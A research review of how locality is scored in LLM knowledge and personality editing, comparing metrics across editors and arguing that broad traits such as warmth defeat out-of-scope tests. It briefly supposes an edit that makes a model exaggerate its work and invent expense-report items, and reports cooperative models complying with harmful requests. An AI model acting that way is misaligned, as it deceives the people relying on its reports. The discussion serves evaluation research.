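The first sum is small when the keys kᵢ of the edited facts produce the desired outputs mᵢ. The second is a regularizer, which penalizes any effect of Δ on the keys kⱼ of other knowledge. The constant λ sets how much that penalty counts and is usually 15,000. The team varied it ten-thousandfold, from 150 to 1.5 million, and each time made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. These are the results in percent:

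| λ | CounterFact, contrastive accuracy | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | zsRE, teacher-forced accuracy | zsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, contrastive accuracy hardly changed with λ, staying between 87.1% and 89.7%. But over the same range of λ, top-1 overlap with the unedited model fell to 74.1%, so by the end the model's first choice had changed on about a quarter of the prompts. KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552.

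The zsRE results are stranger because every edited model scored higher on locality than the unedited one. With λ at 150, the model's first choice stayed the same on only 29.4% of questions, but its accuracy rose by more than four points. This may be because the 2,000 zsRE edits also trained it to answer in the terse style of zsRE.

Wei Liu's team conclude that fixed-answer scores are insensitive and only weakly related to the strength of the regularizer. The evidence for contrastive accuracy is more mixed. They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On Llama, contrastive accuracy reached a τ of 0.87 against the size of the regularizer term, so it ranked the settings in nearly the right order, although its value changed little. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell sharply, from 85.8% before editing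 to 68.5% at the weakest setting.

This test also favours the new measures. The regularizer term measures how far an edit moves one layer's output on other prompts, and behavioural deviation measures how far it moves the model's final output, so it would be surprising if the two gave conflicting results. The team acknowledge that the regularizer's strength doesn't fully determine locality, but consider it a reasonable reference.

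Their comparison of ten editors doesn't depend on the regularizer. They ranked the editors on CounterFact and again on zsRE, assuming that an editor that preserves knowledge well on one dataset should do so on the other. With Llama, the average rank agreement between the datasets was 0.10 for the fixed-answer scores and 0.82 for the new ones. It was 0.11 and 0.62 for GPT-2 XL, and −0.18 and 0.72 for Qwen.

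This comparison puts the old scores at a slight disadvantage, because one of the two old rankings uses contrastive accuracy on CounterFact but teacher-forced accuracy on zsRE. Exact match, which works on both datasets, still reached only 0.28 with Llama.

I find one row of the results more persuasive than the averages.

An editor called RLEdit scored 36.7% on zsRE by teacher-forced accuracy, a fixed-answer score, which was less than two points below the unedited model. But RLEdit's top-1 overlap was 1.65%, meaning the edited model had a new first choice on almost every unrelated question.

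### Only the first token of the reply

Wei Liu's team compare the two models only at the final token of the question, where a model predicts how its reply will begin. They acknowledge that this misses longer-range dependencies and alternative valid continuations, but defend it as a practical compromise.

Scoring only the first token may be misleading for models trained to follow instructions. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that such models write in multiple-choice tests, and found that the probabilities "heavily misrepresent" the text. *Look at the Text* (2024) also cautions against relying on the first token alone. Multiple choice is a rather special task, so the mismatch could be smaller elsewhere. But if a model used to begin its answer with "Hugo" and now begins with "The role went to Hugo Weaving", it loses its top-1 overlap even though it hasn't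 forgotten the fact.

Other researchers have started to use scores that don't need a recorded answer, though not consistently. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and top-k overlap in an appendix, in addition to the standard scores. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, bases its locality score on KL divergence. *HoReN* (2026) checks whether the original and edited models produce the same tokens, so it needs no recorded answer but still compares strings. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) keeps the fixed-answer formulas for both zsRE and CounterFact.

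### A trait has no old and new string

An edit for warmth is supposed to make warm replies of all kinds more common. Someone could write down a cold reply and a warm one, but the edit isn't meant to replace the first with the second, so it has no pair of strings like oᶜ and o∗.

Suppose w(y) is the warmth of a complete reply y, from 0 to 1, as a careful reader would rate it. A model's warmth on a prompt x is then the average over all the replies it might give:

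warmth(x) = Σ f(y | x) · w(y), summed over every reply y

An editor might want to raise this average from 0.5 to 0.7. Many different distributions over replies average 0.7, and no single one is correct. The edit doesn't require any particular reply to become likely, and a cold reply can remain possible. Unlike an edit that makes "Paris" the answer, this edit can also overshoot, since 0.9 might be too warm.

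Now take a user who mentions having failed a driving test, and three possible replies:

| Reply | Text | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| A | I'm so sorry, that's rough. You'll get it next time. | warm |
| B | Ouch! Plenty of great drivers fail once. Shall we plan some practice? | warm |
| C | I'm not sorry, that's life. You'll fail it next time. | cold |

A and B are about equally warm but have no words in common. A and C have opposite tones but share seven of their ten words in the same positions. If A is the recorded answer, B and C both fail exact match, and a word-by-word comparison scores B at 0% and C at 70%.

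Teacher forcing doesn't help, because an evaluator who feeds in "I'm so sorry, that's" has already supplied the warm part of the reply, and even a cold model may well continue with "rough".

Comparing next-token distributions also gets this case backwards. If the original model always gives reply A and an edit makes it always give the unkind reply C, the first word is still "I'm", so the KL divergence at the end of the prompt is zero and the top-1 overlap is 100%. If the edit instead makes it always give B, which is kind like A, the top-1 overlap is zero.

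An evaluator could instead compare the distributions over whole replies. That would detect the switch from A to C, but it would also detect the switch from A to B, without indicating which one matters.

### What happens when researchers supply the strings

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tried giving moral judgments the same form as facts. Each of their roughly 1,200 edits pairs an action with a usual judgment and a replacement. In one, cheating on an exam illustrates "dishonesty" before the edit and "creativity" after. They use ten neighborhood prompts about similar actions to check that the new word hasn't spread.

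On GPT-2 XL, every editing method got the same score when the test was whether the output stayed unchanged. Ripa and Davies switched to the absolute difference in token probability between the two models, where lower is better. The averages for the five methods ranged from 0 to 0.0027. They acknowledge that these excellent scores may reflect the limits of their prompts and metric. One likely reason for the low scores is that any single judgment word has a low probability to begin with. If "irresponsibility" starts at 0.002, an edit that reduced its probability to zero would change the score by only 0.002.

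The edits also look more like changes in vocabulary than in moral outlook. With ROME, the new judgment appeared on 79% of prompts that reworded the verb but on only 27% of those that reworded the action. Ripa and Davies attribute this to ROME's dependence on the subject, which here is the phrase for the action. If the edit had changed the model's judgment of cheating itself, the new judgment should appear whether the prompt says "cheating" or "bending the rules during an exam".

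Multiple-choice tests are another way to measure a trait with fixed answers. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, derived steering vectors for the Big Five traits from 406 fictional characters, each with a continuous score per trait. To test the extraversion vector, they gave Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, such as "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", and had it choose the five that suited it best. Steering reliably shifted these choices but had only limited influence on open-ended writing. An evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice test would have overestimated how much the model's personality had changed.

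*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found a similar gap with persona prompts, which changed questionnaire profiles without correspondingly changing what the models were likely to generate.

Language models' self-descriptions can fail to match their behaviour even when the questionnaire is written for models, rather than by psychologists for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. Human raters and language-model judges both rated free-form replies, and their ratings agreed much better, at 0.51.

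Contreras also tried to measure guardedness by counting phrases from a list of refusals, but the counts correlated at −0.42 with human ratings, so models that used more of these phrases tended to strike people as less guarded. Contreras discarded the list. Counting words worked tolerably for verbosity, correlating at 0.44 with human ratings, but verbosity is about the most favourable case for counting because it is largely a matter of how much text there is.

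People or a language model could rate complete replies instead, and a competent judge would see that A and B are both warm. Mao and colleagues' personality benchmark scores generated text as well as likelihoods. Judges have biases too. In Contreras's data, language model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, twice as strongly as human ratings did. Still, judges' ratings measure something much closer to the trait than any string comparison does. But a warmth rating can't serve as a locality score, because it shows only whether warmth changed, not what else did.

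### Every change counts as damage

Behavioural deviation covers everything else and needs no recorded answer, so it is the better starting point for dispositions. But it also includes the intended change.

Suppose half of a model's replies to a prompt are warm. One edit raises the share to 80%, and another lowers it to 20%. If the evaluator sorts replies only into warm and cold, the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.22 for both edits, even though only one of them moved the share in the direction the editor wanted. Only an edit that left the share at 50% would get a perfect score of zero.

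Comparing whole replies instead of first tokens, or using a better distance measure, would not fix this as long as "unchanged" remains the ideal. For facts, evaluators avoid the problem by measuring deviation only on prompts where the edit should change nothing, such as questions about the Turkish Red Crescent. To do the same for warmth, they would need prompts that a warmer model should answer exactly as before. The number of such prompts depends on the edit's coverage, the share of ordinary prompts within its scope.

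## Why a trait leaves almost nothing outside its scope

Warmth can show in nearly any reply, so there are few prompts that a warmer model should answer exactly as before. An edit that makes a model warmer will therefore tend to score badly on locality, while one that fails to will score well. None of the papers discussed here derives this result, but deriving it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

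### A limit on the locality score

Let c be an edit's coverage, and let g be the share of in-scope prompts on which the edit takes hold. Suppose that taking hold means changing the model's output. The edit then changes the output on at least a share cg of all ordinary prompts, and it may change more through spillover. So

share of unchanged outputs ≤ 1 − cg

Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million depends on where the Space Needle is. Then c is 0.000001, and an edit that works every time can still leave 99.9999% of outputs unchanged. A successful edit can therefore have almost no effect on locality, so researchers who edit facts can reasonably ask for both.

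For warmth, suppose that c is 0.9, which is a guess but seems fair for a general-purpose chatbot. The table shows the highest locality that four edits could reach if they caused no spillover. The last column gives the harmonic mean of g and locality, in the style of Meng and colleagues' combined score.

| Edit | g | Highest possible locality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% |
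| Rarely works | 0.05 | 95.5% | 9.5% |
| Works half the time | 0.5 | 55% | 52.4% |
| Always works | 1 | 10% | 18.2% |

An edit that does nothing gets the best possible locality score. The harmonic mean corrects for this when the edit changes a fact, but not when it changes warmth. With c at 0.9, someone optimizing the harmonic mean would deliberately stop when the edit works on about 54% of in-scope prompts, because the score peaks there. An edit that always works gets roughly a third of the peak score.

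Some edits may rarely work. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), earlier researchers found many behaviours that steering vectors failed to change at any layer or strength, and some that moved in the opposite direction. So if someone reports 95% locality for a steered trait, it is worth checking whether the vector had any effect.

Grading changes by size, instead of counting each as all or nothing, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of replies. If warmth ratings run from 0 to 1, raising the average on a prompt from 0.5 to 0.7 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.2. If the edit does this on 90% of prompts, the average distance over all prompts is at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which looks much less severe than a locality of 10%. But the score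 still penalizes the intended change, and doubling the increase in warmth doubles the minimum distance. For the Space Needle edit, the minimum is at most one in a million.

The limit also depends heavily on coverage, c, which differs between traits and between uses of the same model. Financial caution is relevant when a user asks about a pension but hardly ever when they ask for a synonym. A model used mainly to repair code has fewer chances to be warm than one used for companionship. If a trait had a coverage of 0.05, an edit could succeed every time the trait applied and still leave 95% of outputs unchanged, so success and locality conflict severely only for traits with broad coverage.

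### Scoring only what lies outside

Evaluators score the locality of fact edits only on prompts outside the edit's scope. If they scored warmth edits the same way, an edit without spillover would score 100% no matter how large c was.

An evaluator can still test for damage on the prompts outside a trait's scope, but those prompts are a poor place to look for it. Their scarcity is mostly a nuisance, because the evaluator can collect a larger sample. If c is the share of prompts within the scope, a random sample of 1,000 prompts leaves about 100 outside it when c is 0.9 and about ten when c is 0.99.

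A bigger problem is that the remaining prompts usually can't reveal an edit's side effects. They might include "What is 17 × 23?", "Convert this date to ISO format" and "Return only the file name". These prompts are outside the scope because their answers leave no room for warmth, and that usually leaves no room for the side effects of a warmth edit either. Suppose an edit makes a model warmer but also makes it praise bad business plans. The model could still answer 391 to the multiplication and get a perfect locality score. The test would miss the false praise because it leaves out replies about business plans, where the editor also wanted more warmth.

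Hunter and colleagues' cooperative models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. A more cooperative model should respond differently to requests for help, which puts those requests in scope, so an evaluator who excluded every in-scope prompt might well have missed this harm.

Neighborhood prompts avoid this problem for facts, because spillover to them is likely and nobody thinks their answers should change. For warmth, people would disagree about whether responses to the prompts just outside the scope should change. They might disagree, for example, about whether a warmer model should write a gentler eviction notice, or whether it should soften the news that a user's code failed a test or only the advice that follows. An evaluator has to answer such questions before computing the score, and two sensible evaluators could answer differently and get different scores for the same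 model.

### What one example asks for

Editors often specify a change by giving an example of it. For a disposition, one example is compatible with many scopes.

Suppose a language model has worked on a group project with three other models, and its user asks who did what. An editor trains the model to exaggerate its own share of the work. The editor may want a boastful character for this one scenario, perhaps for a training exercise about teamwork, or may want a generally dishonest model to test a lie detector on. The training example could be the same in both cases.

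The same model now fills in an expense report and adds a taxi ride that never happened. This is rather worrying spillover if the edit was meant only for the group project, but it shows that the edit generalized if the target was honesty in general.

Suppose an evaluator tests an edited model on ten reworded group-project prompts and ten expense reports, and the model exaggerates on nine of the group projects and pads eight of the expense reports. On the narrow reading, only the group projects are in scope, so generalization is 90% and locality is 20%. On the broad reading, all twenty prompts are in scope, so generalization is 85% and locality cannot be measured with these prompts. The same outputs therefore suggest an edit that changes much behavior outside its scope on the narrow reading, but a fairly good edit on the broad one.

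Huang and colleagues formally require that a moral edit change nothing outside the edited scenarios. This constraint would force the narrow reading.

More training examples identify more prompts inside an edit's scope, but they don't by themselves show where the scope ends. If the training set includes expense reports, job applications and exam answers, the editor probably means the edit to cover more than group projects. Somebody still has to decide whether it covers polite white lies, bluffing in poker or an unreliable narrator in a short story.

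Researchers who study what models report about their own training face a related ambiguity. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a language model judge to classify the self-descriptions in which a model admits to a trained behaviour. The judge labels each one broad if it describes a general disposition, or narrow if it describes only the specific behaviour in the training examples. A judge like this could help show which lesson a model has learned, at least if the model describes itself accurately, but it can't show which lesson the editor intended.

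It is much easier to tell what lies outside the scope of a fact edit, because the triple names a subject and a relation. For example, an edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow is not a request to move every Turkish organisation there.

### Where a steering vector applies

The triple also helps mechanically, because ROME's key ties the edit to one subject.

A standard steering vector has no equivalent of that key. In the general recipe that *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives, the researcher simply adds the vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. If h(x) is an activation on prompt x, v is the vector and β is a strength chosen beforehand, the steered activation is

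h′(x) = h(x) + βv

Neither β nor v depends on x, so a model steered towards warmth gets the same change to its activations whether it is consoling a widow or listing prime numbers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) notes that several common steering methods apply uniformly to all inputs. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adds that a constant vector can distort useful directions in the activations and impair performance. Its method instead scales the current activation, so the size of the change depends on the input.

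Shifting a model's activations by a constant amount can change its outputs by varying amounts, because later layers transform the activations and a confident answer can stay the same under a modest shift. For example, the steered model may still give 391 as the product of 17 and 23, with a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99. Stronger steering can do more harm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that both the intended effect and the damage to other capabilities can vary sharply with the layer and the strength of the steering.

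Some newer steering methods adjust the strength to the input. One could also put a classifier in front of the vector, as SERAC does for facts, so that the vector acts only on in-scope prompts. This would protect out-of-scope prompts, such as those about prime numbers. But for a trait with a coverage of 0.9, even a perfect classifier would let the vector act on nine prompts out of ten. The limit of 1 − cg would stay the same, because it does not assume any spillover.

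How far an edit reaches is a separate question from how far it should reach. Plain fine-tuning on a fact does nothing to confine the change to that fact, and on GPT-J it made the false object more likely than the true one on most neighborhood prompts. This was clearly a failure, because the intended scope was small. When a steering vector changes nearly every reply, we can't tell whether it has failed without knowing what the editor wanted.

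### Facts have consequences too

A critic could fairly object that fact edits have unclear scopes too. Facts are connected, so an edit to one should often change others, and nobody has a complete list of which. If fact editing copes with unclear scopes, perhaps disposition editing can too.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, make the best case for the premise of this objection. They treat model editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should adjust its beliefs when it learns something new. Earlier work on model editing sorted other facts into entailed ones, which should change with the edit, and neutral ones, which should stay the same. Hase and colleagues argue that people often can't sort facts this way.

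If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear what probability it should give to Obama being American, because the two could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds, and they point out that it also affects ordinary edits. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other places they could live and little reason to prefer one.

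Other consequences are changes in probability. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should affect our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might disagree. Some edits have consequences that nobody can trace. If the moon were made of cheese, we wouldn't know whether the Apollo astronauts had brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Hase and colleagues say that we could hardly begin to list what else would have to be different about the history of the solar system.

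They also object that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source, evidence or a conversation to help interpret it. This is a milder version of the problem with the group project. The edit could mean that someone moved the tower or that it was always in London, and these have different implications for Seattle's skyline.

To measure how well edits respect such consequences, Hase and colleagues built a small world where they could calculate the right answers. They took facts from Wikidata and added dependencies between them, so that where a person studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model from scratch on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For each edit, the Bayesian model gives the probability a rational agent would assign to other facts.

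One edit changed where a writer named Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited language model did not give the new answer. The table covers all edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent fact, and each figure is the share of prompts on which the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian one.

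| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

By the usual standard this edit is excellent, with perfect efficacy and almost no effect on other subjects. Yet it failed on nearly every fact that should have followed from it. If the language model kept its old answers about those facts, a locality test that treated occupation as unrelated to education would have counted those failures as successes. Warmth presents the same problem on a larger scale. The experiment used one editing method on a very small model, and larger models may draw such inferences better.

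### How large the ripples are

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. They define an edit's severity as the number of facts it should affect. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling has low severity, while moving Rome from Italy to France has high severity because it also changes which country the Colosseum is in and which language people speak in the city.

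Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, checks consequences within two steps of the edited fact in a knowledge graph. The researchers wrote out by hand which relations depend on which. For example, if an edit changes someone's mother, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. Other queries check that independent facts about the subject stay the same. The researchers tested only successful edits, and only queries whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly.

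Existing editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for edits to randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for edits to popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that severity could explain such differences, since a popular subject has more facts attached to it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, beating ROME by an average of 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

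The more recent *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measures missed changes and unwanted changes separately. On GPT-J, averaged over five editors, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with an edit did change, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. These unwanted changes were more common where the facts to be preserved lay close together in the model's internal representation.

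Some of the damage from an edit is unrelated to the edit's meaning. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, collected 11,427 facts and compared a model's hidden states for pairs of them at one middle layer. The more similar the two states, the more an edit to one fact tended to disturb the model's output on the other, even when the facts came from different domains. For example, an edit to a political fact can apparently affect a model's answer about music. The rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editors, though it may be somewhat inflated because they chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances.

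This last finding doesn't make scope any less clear, because the musical fact should have stayed the same and was clearly damaged. The other results do support the objection, because they concern facts that should change. Cohen and colleagues admit that they didn't test distant facts, partly because it is unclear how to determine automatically which ones an edit should affect.

### How far the difference is one of degree

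Facts and traits differ in scope by degree, but the gaps are enormous. Moving Rome to France has a much larger scope than moving the Space Needle, and changing agreeableness has a larger scope still. Even if one ordinary prompt in a thousand depended on which country Rome is in, which is probably too many, a fully successful edit could leave 99.9% of outputs unchanged.

A fuzzy boundary also does much less harm when the scope is small. Nobody knows everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese, but an evaluator can avoid astronomy and test whether the model can still conjugate a French verb. In a similar example from Cohen and colleagues, changing the capital of France shouldn't affect the population of Poland. With a broad trait, an evaluator can't avoid the problem by choosing prompts far from the boundary, because most of those prompts are inside the scope.

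For many facts, evaluators can also label fairly reliably which related facts an edit should change. The follow-up to RippleEdits includes an audit of 600 edits from three datasets, with up to three facts that should change and three that should stay the same for each edit. The labels were correct for 92.8% of the facts that should change and 95.4% of those that should stay the same, and only 2.9% of the sets contained a conflict. The audit shows that evaluators can find good test prompts near an edit, which is enough for a locality test. It provides little evidence about whether they could label every fact, because its facts came from a procedure designed to find clear cases.

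Whole concepts lie somewhere between single facts and traits. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) study unlearning, in which developers try to remove a body of knowledge from a model, such as how anthrax works. They rank Wikipedia topics by their similarity to the removed one, write multiple-choice questions about each, and plot how much accuracy a model loses at each distance. All eight methods they tested reduced accuracy most on topics close to the removed one. For most methods, accuracy recovered further away, but two caused steep losses at every distance.

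Rinberg and colleagues decline to specify an ideal curve of loss against distance from the target, since it depends on what the developer wants. Everyone broadly agrees that the loss should be large near the target and small far from it, but how large it should be in between is unsettled. Removing a topic is therefore harder to score than editing a fact, because someone has to choose how much knowledge of immunology to give up along with knowledge of anthrax. Editing a trait is even harder to score, because a trait has no obvious place among the topics of Wikipedia from which to measure distance, and an edit to agreeableness might be most successful if its effect were the same at every distance.

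Edits to facts and edits to traits come close to differing in kind in one respect. What should follow from a new fact depends on logic, evidence and the model's other beliefs, and the editor doesn't choose it. Hase and colleagues could calculate it exactly in their artificial world. Nobody can calculate in the same way how gentle an eviction notice should become when a model is made warmer, because that depends on what the editor wants. An editor could write those wishes down in detail for evaluators to test against, but the tests would only show whether the model met that editor's specification. I wouldn't overstate this difference, since Hase and colleagues also stress that rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

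The distinction between facts and dispositions only roughly predicts how many prompts an edit should affect. An edit that convinced a model that all its users were young children would change a factual belief, yet the model should then answer a large share of prompts differently. The limit of 1 − cg would apply to that edit just as it does to an edit for warmth. A liking for one brand of tea is a disposition, but it affects so few replies that an evaluator could score the edit's locality almost as easily as that of an edit to a fact about the Space Needle.

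## Tying a trait to a topic so that locality can be scored

An edit to a trait as broad as neuroticism has a small scope if it targets the trait on only one topic, such as the band Coldplay. Evaluators can then measure locality on other topics. But in the main test of this workaround, the editing methods with the best locality scores had mostly failed to give the model the trait, and several later papers on editing personality have dropped the restriction to one topic.

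### Sentiment about bananas

Mitchell and colleagues built the ConvSent dataset to test SERAC and other editors on a chatbot's sentiment instead of its facts. An edit in ConvSent is a short instruction such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative", with no correct reply attached. Of the 15,989 topics, 15,000 come from zsRE and the rest are phrases GPT-3 suggested, such as "ghost hunting". For each topic, a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot wrote ten positive and ten negative opinions, and a sentiment classifier then corrected the labels.

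In-scope prompts ask for an opinion on the edited topic in various wordings, such as "What do you think of bananas?" Prompts about any other topic are out of scope.

After an edit with SERAC, a small BlenderBot gave several reasons for disliking bananas, including that they are too sweet and that it is allergic to them. Since no single reply is correct, Mitchell and colleagues measure how likely the edited model finds the opinions they collected. Let l⁺ be its average log-likelihood per token on opinions with the wanted sentiment, l⁻ the same average on opinions with the opposite sentiment, and l⁺₀ the original model's average on the wanted ones. Then

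edit success = σ(l⁺ − l⁻) · min(1, exp(l⁺ − l⁺₀))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the model has no preference. The second factor drops below 1 if the edit made the wanted opinions less likely, which can happen if the model stops talking about bananas. With invented values of −2.0 for l⁺, −3.0 for l⁻ and −1.8 for l⁺₀, edit success is 0.73 × 0.82, or about 0.60.

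For locality, they use drawdown, with KL divergence as the measure of loss:

drawdown = average of D_KL( f(x) ‖ f∗(x) ) over prompts x about other topics

This is behavioural deviation measured only where the editor wants no change. The new opinion of bananas doesn't count as damage, because the average includes no prompts about bananas.

Mitchell and colleagues report these results for the small BlenderBot, which has 90 million parameters:

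| Editor | Edit success | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.494 | 2.149 |
| Editable neural networks | 0.502 | 3.546 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.506 | 0 |
| SERAC | 0.991 | 0 |

The editable neural networks method trains a model in advance so that it can be edited quickly later. Retrieve-and-prompt uses SERAC's classifier to detect prompts about the edited topic, then adds the edit before the prompt and passes both to the original model. It doesn't change other prompts, so its drawdown is perfect, but its edit success is about what a model with no preference would get.

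SERAC also scores zero, because it too leaves other topics to the original model. For both editors, then, drawdown mainly tests whether the classifier can tell one topic from another. This is fairly easy in ConvSent, which lacks the closely related out-of-scope prompts that Mitchell and colleagues included in their harder factual tests. After an edit about singing in the shower, the comparison might be a question about the end of *Game of Thrones*. A question about singing in a choir would be a harder test.

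### From sentiment to personality

A year later, Mao and colleagues applied the same idea to personality in a benchmark called PersonalityEdit. They chose neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness from the Big Five because these traits show most distinctly in a short opinion. To make the opinions more than simple praise or complaint, they divided each trait into narrower facets, such as anxiety and depression for neuroticism.

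The benchmark has 2,000 topics, split into 1,600 for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing. Mao and colleagues picked fairly popular topics because language models tend to write better about them. GPT-4 wrote nine opinions per topic. For the French town of Arras, an extraverted opinion is that people should visit for the history and culture, and a neurotic one is that even beautiful places don't always make people happy. Mao and colleagues checked the opinions on 200 topics by hand, trained a classifier on the better ones to recognise the three traits, and used it to filter the rest.

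Each edit pairs a trait with a topic, called the inner topic. All other topics are outer topics. The model should show the trait when giving its opinion of the inner topic and keep its original output on the outer ones. Mao and colleagues call this a "straightforward editing scope", which seems right.

"Editing Personality for Large Language Models" takes edit success and drawdown from ConvSent and calculates both from the likelihoods of opinions written by GPT-4. The edited model also writes its own opinion of the inner topic, and trait accuracy is the share of these opinions that the classifier assigns to the wanted trait. For a further score, GPT-4 rates how well the model's opinions from before and after the edit fit adjectives such as "nervous" and "irritable".

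The comparison covers MEND, SERAC and two editors that work through the prompt: IKE, or in-context knowledge editing, which adds examples, and a plain instruction. These are the results on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta:

| Editor | Edit success (%) | Drawdown | Trait accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 51.7 | 0.22 | no fluent text to score |
| MEND | 48.6 | 0.79 | 29.8 |
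| IKE | 45.8 | 14.11 | 72.0 |
| Prompt | 35.3 | 23.83 | 68.5 |

SERAC's replies were not fluent enough to score, even though the first two columns suggest that it is the best editor and MEND the second best. MEND's accuracy was 29.8% after Mao and colleagues removed its incoherent outputs. If each trait is the target equally often, a model that ignores the edit will match the target about a third of the time, whatever its own personality, so MEND did no better than no edit at all.

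### Why failed edits scored best

SERAC and MEND failed in different ways. SERAC uses a much smaller model to answer questions about the inner topic, and that model had difficulty producing complete sentences. Outer-topic questions never reach that model, so drawdown stays low however poor its output is.

MEND has no such division, because it changes the weights of Llama itself. It had little effect on the outer topics, but on the inner topic it broke some replies without giving the rest the wanted personality. The change may have been too weak or moved the model in a direction unrelated to the trait. Drawdown can't reveal either problem, because it excludes the inner topic by design.

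Edit success is supposed to catch failures on the inner topic, but it missed them here because it depends on the probability the edited model assigns to sentences that GPT-4 wrote. Given the start of a gloomy sentence about Arras, a model may assign a decent probability to each next word and still be unable to write a sentence of its own. Teacher forcing inflates the scores of fact-editing methods for much the same reason. Conversely, a prompted Llama can write a good gloomy opinion in its own words but get a lower score because it assigns a low probability to GPT-4's wording.

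Mao and colleagues suggest that MEND and SERAC do well on edit success and drawdown because they are trained on a loss similar to these measures. They also conclude that the two measures "may not be entirely reliable" for edits to opinions. Trait accuracy is also open to doubt, because the classifier helped choose the data and must assign one of three traits to any text. But GPT-4 also rated IKE and the plain prompt far above MEND on this model, so the overall pattern is probably right.

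A topic-tied edit need not damage locality to work. Hardly any ordinary prompts concern Arras, so the coverage limit allows an edit that works every time and changes almost nothing else. High drawdown also isn't evidence that an edit worked. On GPT-J, the plain prompt had a drawdown of 12.23 and a trait accuracy of 34.5%, so it changed the answers on outer topics without reliably producing the trait. With IKE, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a drawdown of 7.31, about half that of the 7-billion-parameter model, at almost the same accuracy of 71%.

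IKE and the plain prompt probably have high drawdown because the extra text stays in place when the question is about something else. If so, an easy remedy is to use a classifier like SERAC's to remove that text from questions about outer topics. This is essentially the retrieve-and-prompt method, which had zero drawdown in 2022 but couldn't change the small BlenderBot's sentiment. Llama-2 follows such prompts much better, so combining it with this method might well have reached about 70% accuracy with very little drawdown. Mao and colleagues didn't include this combination in their comparison.

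### Later personality editors

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, use the topics from PersonalityEdit but don't confine the trait to one of them. They prompt a model to answer with each of the three personalities and train a simple linear classifier at every layer to recognise, from the activations, which one the prompt asked for. Then they use these classifiers to edit the model as it writes. If R is the activation at some layer, and w and b are the classifier's weights and bias for the wanted trait, they add

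Δ = (σ⁻¹(p) − b − w·R) · w / ‖w‖²

Multiplying out w·(R + Δ) + b gives σ⁻¹(p), so the classifier now assigns the wanted trait the probability p that the editor chose. Ju and colleagues repeat this at each layer for each new token, skipping any layer where the classifier already detects the trait. The size of the change depends on the activation, but the formula has no term for the topic, so a model edited this way should sound as anxious about Coldplay as about Arras.

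In a difficult test of the method, the system prompt specified one trait while the edit pushed towards another. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed the edited trait rather than the prompted one 44.3% of the time on average, compared with 32.7% for IKE and 30.3% for MEND. Turning neurotic replies into agreeable ones worked only 3.1% of the time.

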